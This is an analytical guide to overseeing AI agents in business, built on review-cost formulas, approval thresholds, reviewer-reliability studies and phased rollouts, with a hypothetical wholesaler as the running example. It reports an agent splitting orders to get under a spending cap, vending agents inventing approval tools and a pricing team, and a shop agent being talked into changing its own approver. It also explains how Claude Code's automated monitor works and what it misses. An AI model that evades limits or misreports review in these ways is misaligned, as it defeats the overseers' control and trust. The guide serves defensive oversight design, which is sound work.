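According to Aghion and Tirole, urgency also gives a subordinate real authority, because the superior has no time to investigate. An AI agent that submits every order ten minutes before the supplier's deadline would gain authority this way, even if nobody intended it. Aghion and Tirole also argue that delegating formal authority encourages subordinates to gather information, because nobody will overrule them. That benefit may matter less for an AI agent, which the company can program to check the records.

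### When does a review pay for itself?

A review is worth its cost when

p × k × L > r

where p is the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, k is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from a wrong decision, and r is the cost of the review.

The committee used this rule to set the refund agent's limit. It assumed that 2% of refunds are wrong, that a clerk catches 80% of the wrong ones, and that each review costs $4 in clerk time. A review therefore prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × L, or 0.016 × L, which exceeds $4 when L is above $250. For a $60 refund, the average loss prevented is 96 cents. If all 24,000 yearly requests were for $60, reviewing them would cost $96,000 and save about $23,000.

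L is the amount the company would lose, which may be much less than the invoice amount. Suppose reviewing an order takes $16 of the purchasing manager's time, and the other figures stay the same. A review then pays when the loss would exceed $1,000. A mistaken order of fresh fish might be a total loss, so she should review fish orders above $1,000. If surplus napkins cost the wholesaler only a tenth of their price in storage and discounts, the threshold would be $10,000, so the $8,000 cap would apply first.

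The rule can also give the error probability at which a review becomes worthwhile for a given refund.

| Refund | Review pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $60 | 8.3% |
| $100 | 5% |
| $250 | 2% |
| $1,000 | 0.5% |

A single dollar threshold does not account for these differences in risk. If one in ten claims without a photograph turns out to be false, a clerk should review even a $60 claim that has no photograph.

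### Can the agent decide when to ask?

Ideally, an agent would estimate its own chance of error and ask for help accordingly. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule under which the agent asks when its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. This version of the rule assumes that the human reviewer is always right.

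They then tested eight language models on records of real human decisions, including hotel cancellations and loan approvals. Each model received a case and a statement of how accurate predictions in such cases usually were, then made its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or ask a person. The accuracy at which a model asked a person half the time varied widely, even within one model family. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Without the accuracy statement, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition tested.

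Explaining the costs helped some models. GPT-5-mini made the right choice between acting and asking 65% of the time at first, and 87% once it had the cost ratio and more time to reason. For Qwen3.5-9B, the cost ratio alone raised the figure only from 62% to 64%. After further training on worked examples, it chose correctly almost every time, but this fell to about 84% when the researchers removed the accuracy statement, which a refund agent would rarely get.

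These are mostly small models, and the strongest current ones may assess themselves better. But a company can't assume that a new version of the same model will escalate decisions to people as often as the old one did. As with the model-based checks on refunds, the agent's escalations should only add to the reviews that the dollar threshold already requires.

### Errors that spread and reviewers who tire

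The review rule treats each decision separately, but one unreviewed error can cause others, as when a wrong stock count leads to a wrong order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes this effect in a formula for the cost per action:

T(a) = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r is again the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, the company should review everything when h is greater than r and nothing when h is less than r. If errors spread and h is less than r, the value of a with the lowest cost is (r − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1.

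For a $60 refund with a 2% chance of error, h is $1.20 and r is $4. If β is 1.5, the wholesaler should check 22% of such refunds. If β is below about 1.17, it should check none of them. The answer therefore depends heavily on β, which the wholesaler would struggle to estimate. Unlike mistaken stock counts, which clearly can spread, mistaken refunds probably don't spread much, though customers may tell each other about an agent that pays too easily. Whatever β is, the wholesaler needs to check a few small refunds at random to know whether the 2% is right.

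The catch rate k isn't fixed either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests pile up, so the best threshold depends on how many requests it generates. If the wholesaler lowers its refund threshold from $250 to $100 to be safe, and the extra work cuts the clerks' catch rate from 80% to 40%, a review is worth its cost only for refunds above $500. The company then pays for more reviews, but the clerks check the large refunds that most need review less reliably. The wholesaler should measure the catch rate at the workload it plans to impose, since the 80% is only an assumption.

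### What a dollar threshold misses

Some decisions need approval whatever they cost. If a restaurant orders a sauce that is out of stock and the agent substitutes one containing peanuts, the price may differ by $2, but the mistake could kill a diner. In principle, the wholesaler could put this into the formula. With a loss of $1 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error and an 80% catch rate, a review would be worth $80. But the wholesaler has no data on such rare events, so the chance of error is a guess, and changing it to 1 in a million would reduce the review's value to 80 cents. A fixed rule that a person must approve any substitution involving an allergen is more dependable.

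Besides high-stakes actions, IMDA recommends considering approval for irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. A spending cap may not catch irreversible actions. Deleting the wholesaler's only record of a customer's allergies costs nothing, and an email accepting a supplier's new contract terms may not lead to a payment for months. IMDA's example of unusual behaviour is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The wholesaler could use a similar test for orders. If it usually buys $700 of napkins at a time, an order for $3,000 should go to the manager even though it is well below the $8,000 cap.

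Every approval rule must also specify what happens when the approver is unreachable. IMDA suggests refusing the action by default. That works for refunds, since the restaurant can wait until morning, but a refused order of fish may leave the wholesaler with nothing to sell. The wholesaler should name a second approver in advance for urgent orders.

### Dayos sorts requests by severity and reversibility

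Dayos, a business software company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, set its approval rules without using dollar amounts. According to IMDA, before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
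|---|---|---|
| 60%: low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user is satisfied, with no engineer involved |
| 30%: moderate severity, partly reversible | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between programs | Finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10%: high severity, hard to reverse | Changes to live software, security settings or permissions | Nothing |

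A reviewer audits a sample of the fully automated requests every two weeks, using the agent's recorded reasoning and a confidence score. Dayos considers this enough because someone can correct any error without lasting damage. That seems right for a status question but doubtful for a password reset. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back in a minute, but the impostor may already have copied the files, and the audit would come too late to prevent it. Dayos should probably require proof of identity before the agent resets anything, and treat requests for access to sensitive systems as more severe than the rest.

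Its third question is useful because it identifies approvals that would involve no real review. A company still has to decide what to do when the answer is "no". The agent may as well proceed alone if the action is harmless, but it shouldn't take a dangerous action that nobody can realistically review.

### Tencent sets approvals by type of action

Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use CodeBuddy, an agent that writes, tests and deploys software. According to IMDA, its default approval rules depend on the type of action.

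| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, valid for the current session |
| Running a system command | Approval, which then stays valid for that project or command |
| Fetching something from the internet | Approval |
| Using an external tool | Rules that allow, ask or refuse, plus a trust check on a newly connected server |

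Users can loosen the defaults for low-risk projects, such as a prototype with no live credentials, and tighten them for projects that handle secrets or live systems. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains the command in plain language, including any side effects.

Sorting by type of action is crude but easy to enforce, because software can distinguish a read from an edit without judging whether either is wise. Reading needs no approval by default, yet the coding assistant that leaked live passwords in November began by reading configuration files. The lasting approval for system commands is riskier, since a command can delete far more than a single edit can. Tencent partly addresses this by monitoring for suspicious commands, which need fresh approval even if they resemble one the user has already allowed. For example, if a developer has approved a command that downloads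 documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file to the computer, CodeBuddy can stop and ask again.

Neither company has published error rates for these rules, so the rules are better evidence of what engineers will tolerate than of how much harm such rules prevent. The wholesaler could combine the two approaches with its own dollar limits, using the type of action to decide whether the agent may act at all and the amount to decide whether it may act alone.

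### Splitting an order to stay below the limit

The ordering agent tries to buy $9,600 of napkins. The software rejects the order because it exceeds $8,000, so the agent places two orders of $4,800 and both go through. Agents often respond to an error message by trying another way to meet their goal, and smaller orders are an obvious option, so the agent may not have intended to evade the manager.

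The same thing can happen with refunds. A restaurant reports that ten $60 cases of glasses arrived broken, and the agent pays ten refunds of $60. A rule of one refund per item doesn't stop this, because each refund is for a different item. But all ten depend on a single decision about whether to believe the restaurant, and if that decision is wrong, the wholesaler loses $600. Reviewing each refund separately would cost $4 per refund to prevent an average loss of 96 cents, while reviewing the whole claim once would cost about $4 to prevent an average loss of $9.60. Thresholds should therefore apply to the combined amount that depends on one decision, which for refunds means the total of all payments on one delivery.

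For stock, the wholesaler could total its orders for each item over the previous seven days, across all agents and suppliers. It can test this rule with dummy orders.

| Test | Limit on each order | Limit on each item over seven days |
|---|---|---|
| $9,600 of napkins in one order | Waits for the manager | Waits for the manager |
| Two $4,800 napkin orders on one day | Both go through | The second waits |
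| $4,800 of napkins from each of two suppliers | Both go through | The second waits |
| $4,800 of napkins and $4,800 of glasses | Both go through | Both go through |
| Two $4,800 napkin orders eight days apart | Both go through | Both go through |

The last test shows that the seven-day limit still misses some split orders. A longer period would catch more of them but would also stop more ordinary restocking. The manager can instead look for patterns, such as a cluster of orders just under $8,000 or a new order for an item that is already on its way.

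A limit on total spending, like the daily limit on refunds, also stops splitting, but it leaves the agent free to spend the whole allowance on one product. Galperti studied when to add category limits to a total limit, using the example of a government that always wants to spend more than its citizens do but doesn't favour any particular public service. He found that category limits are most useful when this bias toward spending is weak. The total limit should then be generous, so it doesn't prevent overspending on a single category. When the bias is strong, the total limit should be so tight that it always constrains spending, and category limits would only distort how the agent divides the money. If the wholesaler's agent over-orders only slightly, it should therefore have both a generous monthly budget and a limit for each product.

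## How well people and other AI systems review an AI's decisions

Spending limits and approval thresholds determine which decisions reach a reviewer, but they don't ensure that the reviewer will notice a bad one. The wholesaler's $250 refund threshold is based on the assumption that clerks catch 80% of wrong refunds, which the wholesaler has never tested.

An approval step is a point where software waits for someone's consent. A review is effective only if it would probably stop a wrong decision, so the reviewer needs time, information, expertise and the freedom to refuse. A clerk with 30 seconds per claim doesn't have time to open the courier's record. A purchasing manager who sees only the agent's own stock figure has no independent information to check it against. IMDA points out that people who have an agent write software for them may lack the engineering knowledge to judge the result.

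A reviewer's freedom to refuse is easy to overlook, because a reviewer can have a "reject" button and still be under pressure not to use it. Suppose a clerk can approve a claim with one click but has to explain every refusal in writing, and her manager judges her by the length of the queue. She will probably approve doubtful claims. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking for a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects, so that approving is no longer easier.

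### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks risky actions instead and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence behind the company's decision to switch most subscribers to auto mode in August.

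Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check. The company published five of the figures below, and the other four are calculated from them by subtraction.

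| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

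The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding human testers to the check would have helped very little. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16, so the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too.

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it sells partly on the promise of fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. Programmers protecting their own work might be more careful. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and even more people might miss a subtler mistake.

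Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. People doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step.

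Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure if reviewers get only a few such changes and examine them carefully, rather than reaching them after dozens of other prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they are reviewing carefully or rubber-stamping. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%, but so would a reviewer who rejected 30 requests at random and caught only about one of the dangerous ones. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests should have been rejected.

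Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, so they do push back in some circumstances. They may well read a plan more closely than a single command, but plans might also be wrong more often, or differ from what the user wanted in ways unrelated to safety.

The planted commands are more informative because each had a known right answer, so their 13.6% catch rate can be used in the rule for when a review pays for itself. If 2% of refunds are wrong and a review costs $4, using 13.6% instead of the assumed 80% raises the wholesaler's threshold from $250 to about $1,470.

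Refund clerks may do much better than Anthropic's testers, so the wholesaler should test its own staff before adopting the new figure. The figure would mean only that inattentive review of a $1,400 refund costs more than it saves, not that the agent could safely pay $1,400 alone. Even above $1,470, an inattentive reviewer would let through about six of every seven wrong refunds. Protection against large losses shouldn't depend on anyone's attention. For instance, the wholesaler could keep the agent's hard limit at $250 and have a driver collect the broken goods before anyone pays a larger claim.

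### Automation bias in business decisions

Some of the most worrying evidence on automation bias comes from hiring. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models used for personnel work, cites an experiment in which people given recommendations by a racially biased AI system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Those without recommendations chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

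X0PA, a recruitment software company described by IMDA, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. It shows them the agent's matching scores and the reasons for its ranking, and trains them to watch for cases the agent handles badly, such as unusual career paths. The hiring experiment suggests a weakness in this design if recruiters see the ranking before forming their own view. They could score a sample of candidates without seeing the ranking, then compare the two.

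The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. At the wholesaler, a clerk who has to retype a claim to change the proposed amount will probably leave more wrong amounts uncorrected than one who can edit the figure on the screen.

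Reviewers can also work hard but look at the wrong evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The reviewers ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied substantially. Similarly, a refund clerk could check the order number, the price and the customer's history without learning whether the glasses broke.

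Better displays may not make people's reviews more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested different ways of showing people what an agent had done. With a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small but important errors. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. A company that judged the new display by speed or staff opinion would wrongly conclude that review had improved.

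But there is good evidence that specialists show less automation bias on tasks that suit their work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used specialists on tasks that suited their work, and the few studies that found bias under similar conditions found much less of it. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

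The same criticism applies to Anthropic's testers, which is a reason to expect better reviews from a purchasing manager who knows her suppliers and has to answer for her budget. But incentives don't prevent fatigue, and she may still review her forty-first order of the day less carefully than her first.

The clerk's skill may also decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an automated system erodes the abilities that oversight requires, so people are least prepared for the rare cases in which they are most needed. A clerk who has spent a year approving drafts may no longer recognize a false breakage claim. The wholesaler could have each clerk handle a few claims a day without the agent's draft. That would keep clerks in practice and give the wholesaler human decisions to compare with the agent's.

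### How an automated check works and what it misses

No one can check every step of a long task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls step-by-step human approval impossible by construction for an agent that plans and acts over a long period. Many companies will therefore want software to do some of the reviewing.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, explains how its check works:

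1. Fixed rules let through actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. For everything else, an AI model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons about the action at length and decides again.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent learns why and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, a person has to step in.

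The third step reduces false alarms but lets through more actions that overstep the agent's instructions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the quick answer alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. If the false alarm rates were the same for the wholesaler's 66 daily requests, the quick answer would wrongly hold five or six refunds a day, and the full process about one every four days.

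In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to clean up a code change hasn't agreed to have its history overwritten. The wholesaler could have the same problem if a manager writes "sort out the bistro's complaint" and the agent takes this as approval for a $900 credit.

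The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. Anthropic withholds these because the agent might argue for a bad action, and a document might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included them, the check did worse on actions that overstepped. The independence of a reviewer's information seems to matter more than the amount. For refunds, an AI reviewer could compare the proposed payment with the wholesaler's policy and the delivery record, without reading the refund agent's case for paying.

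Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with invented attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic still says that the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that someone who already approves every action carefully would arguably be worse off switching to it. The experiment with the testers suggests that few people stay that careful for long.

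### Project Vend's AI manager

Anthropic's automated check only allows or blocks actions. An AI reviewer could also act as a manager, making business judgements about another agent's proposals. Anthropic tried this in *Project Vend* (2025), which ran small shops in the company's offices with Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI agents by having them run businesses. In the first phase, a version of Claude ran a shop alone and lost money, partly because it gave discounts indiscriminately. In the second phase, Anthropic added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on the shopkeeper's financial requests.

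Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The manager also refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Like the 97%, that ratio doesn't prove the review was bad, since most of the requests could have been reasonable. The effect on revenue is better evidence. The manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and the shop lost the entire revenue on both. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite the manager.

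The two agents also missed some of the same things. An employee asked the shop to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would know that law either, but they might hesitate over such an odd request at an office snack shop. Anthropic says the manager shared the other agent's weaknesses because both ran on the same underlying model.

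Written procedures helped more. Before quoting on a new product, the shopkeeper now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its prices and promised waits both increased, but they became more realistic. Separating roles also seemed to help, with a third agent taking over custom clothing and other merchandise so the shopkeeper could concentrate on food and drink. These are Anthropic's impressions, and it also introduced newer models and better tools during the experiment, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

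Another incident concerned who the reviewer was. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that his whole department had backed one choice. The shopkeeper ended up announcing that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse it. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own approver, so the wholesaler should keep the list of approvers in a system its agents can't edit.

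Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the oversight of seven AI-run vending machines. Other AI agents watched for misconduct, but to save money they read only short, overlapping stretches of messages, so they often couldn't tell whether an agent was telling the truth. Andon Labs also periodically had a reasoning model review the longer records.

Some of the vending agents' false statements were about review. One agent claimed to use a tool that filled an online shopping cart and then paused for a person to approve the purchase, but it had no such tool. Another invented a pricing team and said that at least two members reviewed every price change. A company should therefore accept an approval only if it comes from the approver's own login.

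Human review worked in one case. A customer pretending to have a $1 million budget asked a vending agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some, and a human reviewer stopped the email. Human review suits this kind of email because it is rare and a person can see at a glance that something is wrong.

### What Andon Labs' shops have shown in 2026

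Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run, and the results vary with the difficulty of the job. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June that a vending machine agent had become so good that he doubted people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But when about 25 journalists sent another agent dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It did reject a forged letter on hotel stationery.

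An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. The original budget was $21,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. An Andon Labs employee thought Mona had no record of its earlier orders because they had dropped out of the text the model can consider at one time.

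A reviewer who saw only the latest order might have approved it, since one box of gloves looks reasonable. The approval screen should therefore also show recent orders and current stock. Catching some of Mona's other mistakes required local knowledge. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Any of the baristas could have stopped the order if they had seen it first.

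Luna, an agent running on Claude at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker came in late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and they reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Reviewing each of Luna's proposals would not have revealed this problem, because Luna had failed to propose anything. To catch omissions, a reviewer needs a list of what should have happened, such as a monthly report of every worker with more than three late arrivals.

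Neither business has done well. Stan reports that the shop had made no profit by August, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's account of finding no customers there in September. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in. Many shops and cafés run by people also fail, so the losses are weaker evidence about AI management than the individual mistakes are.

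### Blind spots and habits that AI systems share

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may approve a mistake it would have made itself, and may unduly favor the agent's style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations with AI systems as screeners. Candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. An AI purchasing reviewer might similarly find an order more convincing if the justification came from the same model.

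Switching to another company's model probably helps, but models from different developers can share a bias. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested several models on versions of the same résumé that expressed different attitudes to AI. Most preferred the other versions to the one that stressed verification, accountability and human oversight. A company that screens applicants this way could hire fewer people who would make good reviewers. *BiasLab* found that the models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, and advises companies not to rely on a model's opinion when deciding whether to use AI for recruitment.

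Agents that work together may also pick up habits from each other. Andon Labs noticed that many models' language seemed to become more grandiose as they exchanged messages with other models. Cheating might spread the same way if an agent sees a teammate get away with it, and an AI reviewer that reads the agents' conversations might also be influenced. It is safer to show the reviewer only the proposed action and the relevant records, and to stop agents from seeing which of their teammates' shortcuts passed review.

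### Improving review and measuring it

The simplest improvement is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Too many requests can lead people to switch off the checks, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. The wholesaler's purchasing manager could review one weekly ordering plan instead of 30 separate orders. She could then see the total and notice that napkins appear twice. She needs enough time to read the plan, and software has to hold any order that departs from what she approved. IMDA adds that requests should be short and clear about the risk, and that letting a reviewer edit a plan may be more productive than asking for a yes or no.

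The wholesaler also needs to know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Most of the available measures can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate: the share of proposals that a reviewer rejects or changes | A sudden fall may mean that reviewers have stopped looking | A good agent also produces a low rate |
| Response time | Nobody can read a claim and open its photograph in two seconds | A slow reviewer may be checking the wrong evidence |
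| Differences between reviewers | One clerk rejects far fewer claims than colleagues with similar work | All the clerks may share the same bad habit |
| Planted test cases | The share of known mistakes that reviewers catch | Staff may learn to recognise the planted cases |

IMDA recommends the first three. Planted cases test reviewers most directly, because the company already knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that without a known right answer, it is hard to prove that an AI system's advice improperly swayed a reviewer. For decisions with no agreed right answer, such as which of two good candidates to hire, the company could plant the same application under two different names and see whether reviewers treat them differently.

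Anthropic's experiment is a good model for the refund desk. The wholesaler could insert one false claim into the clerks' queue each working day, with a convincing recommendation from the agent to pay it, and set the payment program to discard the claim if a clerk approves it. Clerks should know that the wholesaler does this, but not which claims are false. Some planted claims should come late in a shift, because Anthropic's testers did worst then. The wholesaler should also plant some valid claims, since a clerk who refuses everything would catch every false one.

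Planting one false claim a day gives about 20 results a month. If the clerks catch 16, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. The wholesaler therefore needs about five months of results before it can rely on the 80% in its formula, although a result as low as 3 out of 20 would justify acting at once.

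The wholesaler should choose an AI reviewer built on a different model from the refund agent's, and test it on the same planted claims as the clerks. How much the clerks add then depends on how many of the AI reviewer's misses they catch. Suppose the clerks miss 20 of 100 false claims and the AI reviewer misses 15. If the misses are unrelated, about three claims will get past both, so the clerks will catch about 12 that the AI reviewer misses. If 12 get past both, the clerks will catch only three, and the wholesaler would do better to have them do a different kind of check, such as phoning the driver who made the delivery.

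## Phased rollout and the evidence needed to extend authority

In a phased rollout, a company gives an AI system authority in steps and uses the system's record at each step to decide on the next. The wholesaler set its refund agent's limits using assumed figures, including a 2% error rate. A phased rollout lets the wholesaler check those figures against measured results before much money depends on them.

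### From shadow mode to wider action

Four stages are enough for most uses. For the restaurant with the broken glasses, they work like this:

- Shadow mode: the agent decides the claim and software records its decision, but nobody carries it out. A clerk handles the claim without seeing what the agent decided.
- Proposals only: the clerk sees the agent's draft and decides whether to pay.
- Action within small limits: the agent pays claims of up to $100 itself and drafts an answer to the rest.
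- Wider action: the agent pays claims up to its full limit of $250.

Shadow mode carries little risk, but it compares the agent with people who also make mistakes. If the agent would refuse a $60 claim that the clerk pays, someone has to find out who was right, for instance by asking the driver. Shadow mode also can't show how customers will respond to the agent. Once the agent starts paying refunds within seconds, some restaurants may notice the speed and send more doubtful claims.

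At the proposals stage, the wholesaler should count all errors in the agent's drafts, including those the clerk corrected. Otherwise the agent will seem more accurate than it is.

### Users, tools, systems and amounts

IMDA suggests controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. A business that lets an agent spend money can also control how much it spends.

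| What grows | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Restaurants that have been customers for two years | All customers |
| Tools | Paying refunds | Also booking a driver to collect broken goods |
| Systems | Order and delivery records | Also the drivers' timetable |
| Amounts | $100 per refund, $1,000 a day | $250 per refund, $5,000 a day |

The wholesaler should extend the agent's permissions one at a time. If it includes new customers and raises the refund limit in the same week, and errors then increase, it won't know which change to reverse. A good record is also better evidence for some extensions than for others. Judging a $200 claim takes much the same skill as judging a $60 one, but a new tool allows mistakes that the agent has never had the chance to make. The agent should therefore start in shadow mode with the new tool, while keeping its authority to pay refunds.

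Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, has used this approach for AI coding agents. In October 2025 it introduced two, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. According to IMDA, GovTech limited the first phase to its own developers, because it could train them, and to systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less data. In that phase, the agents also could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

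To prepare for the next phase, GovTech set up central logging, tried out a way for agents in an isolated environment to reach approved outside tools, and had testers attack the safeguards. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to vendors and contractors. GovTech is introducing outside tools on a separate timetable, starting with the design program Figma and giving its own developers access first.

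The lessons from the first phase were mostly practical, such as the need to fix network settings and simplify the setup. GovTech also found that people were getting tired of approving commands, so it let users choose a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can run some commands without asking. The sandbox gives the agent more autonomy but limits the damage a bad command can do.

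IMDA's account is a good example of the order in which to widen access, but it has no error counts or pass marks, so it doesn't help a company decide how good a record has to be. GovTech added a third agent, Claude Code, in April 2026, and six months of experience with the other two is only limited evidence of how it behaves.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent makes n independent decisions with no serious errors, such as repeated payments of the same claim. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians say the run rules out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time.

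To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. At 66 refund requests a day, the wholesaler would need this long for each level of proof:

| Serious-error rate to rule out | Clean decisions needed | Time at the refund desk |
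|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 46 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 15 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 years |

These figures assume no serious errors. With one, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 4,700 decisions. The wholesaler also has to set the length of the trial in advance, because if it extends every failed trial until the figures look better, a bad agent will pass more than 5% of the time.

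The decisions must also be independent, and decisions on several claims about the same delivery are not. If each delivery leads to three claims, and the decisions on them are either all right or all wrong, 3,000 decisions count as only 1,000 independent ones, and the limit is 0.3%.

A clean record also means only that reviewers found no errors. If reviewers find 80% of serious errors, 3,000 decisions with none found put the true rate of serious errors below about 0.125%. If they find only 13.6%, as Anthropic's hired testers did, the upper limit is about 0.74%.

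No trial the wholesaler could afford would distinguish an agent that risks rare, very large losses from a safe one. Suppose each refund carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error that costs $1 million. The agent would have a 97% chance of completing a trial of 3,000 refunds without such an error, but about a 21% chance of making at least one over a year of 24,000 refunds. Only a limit can contain such a loss. A cap on daily payments, for example, works even if no one has ever seen the error it guards against.

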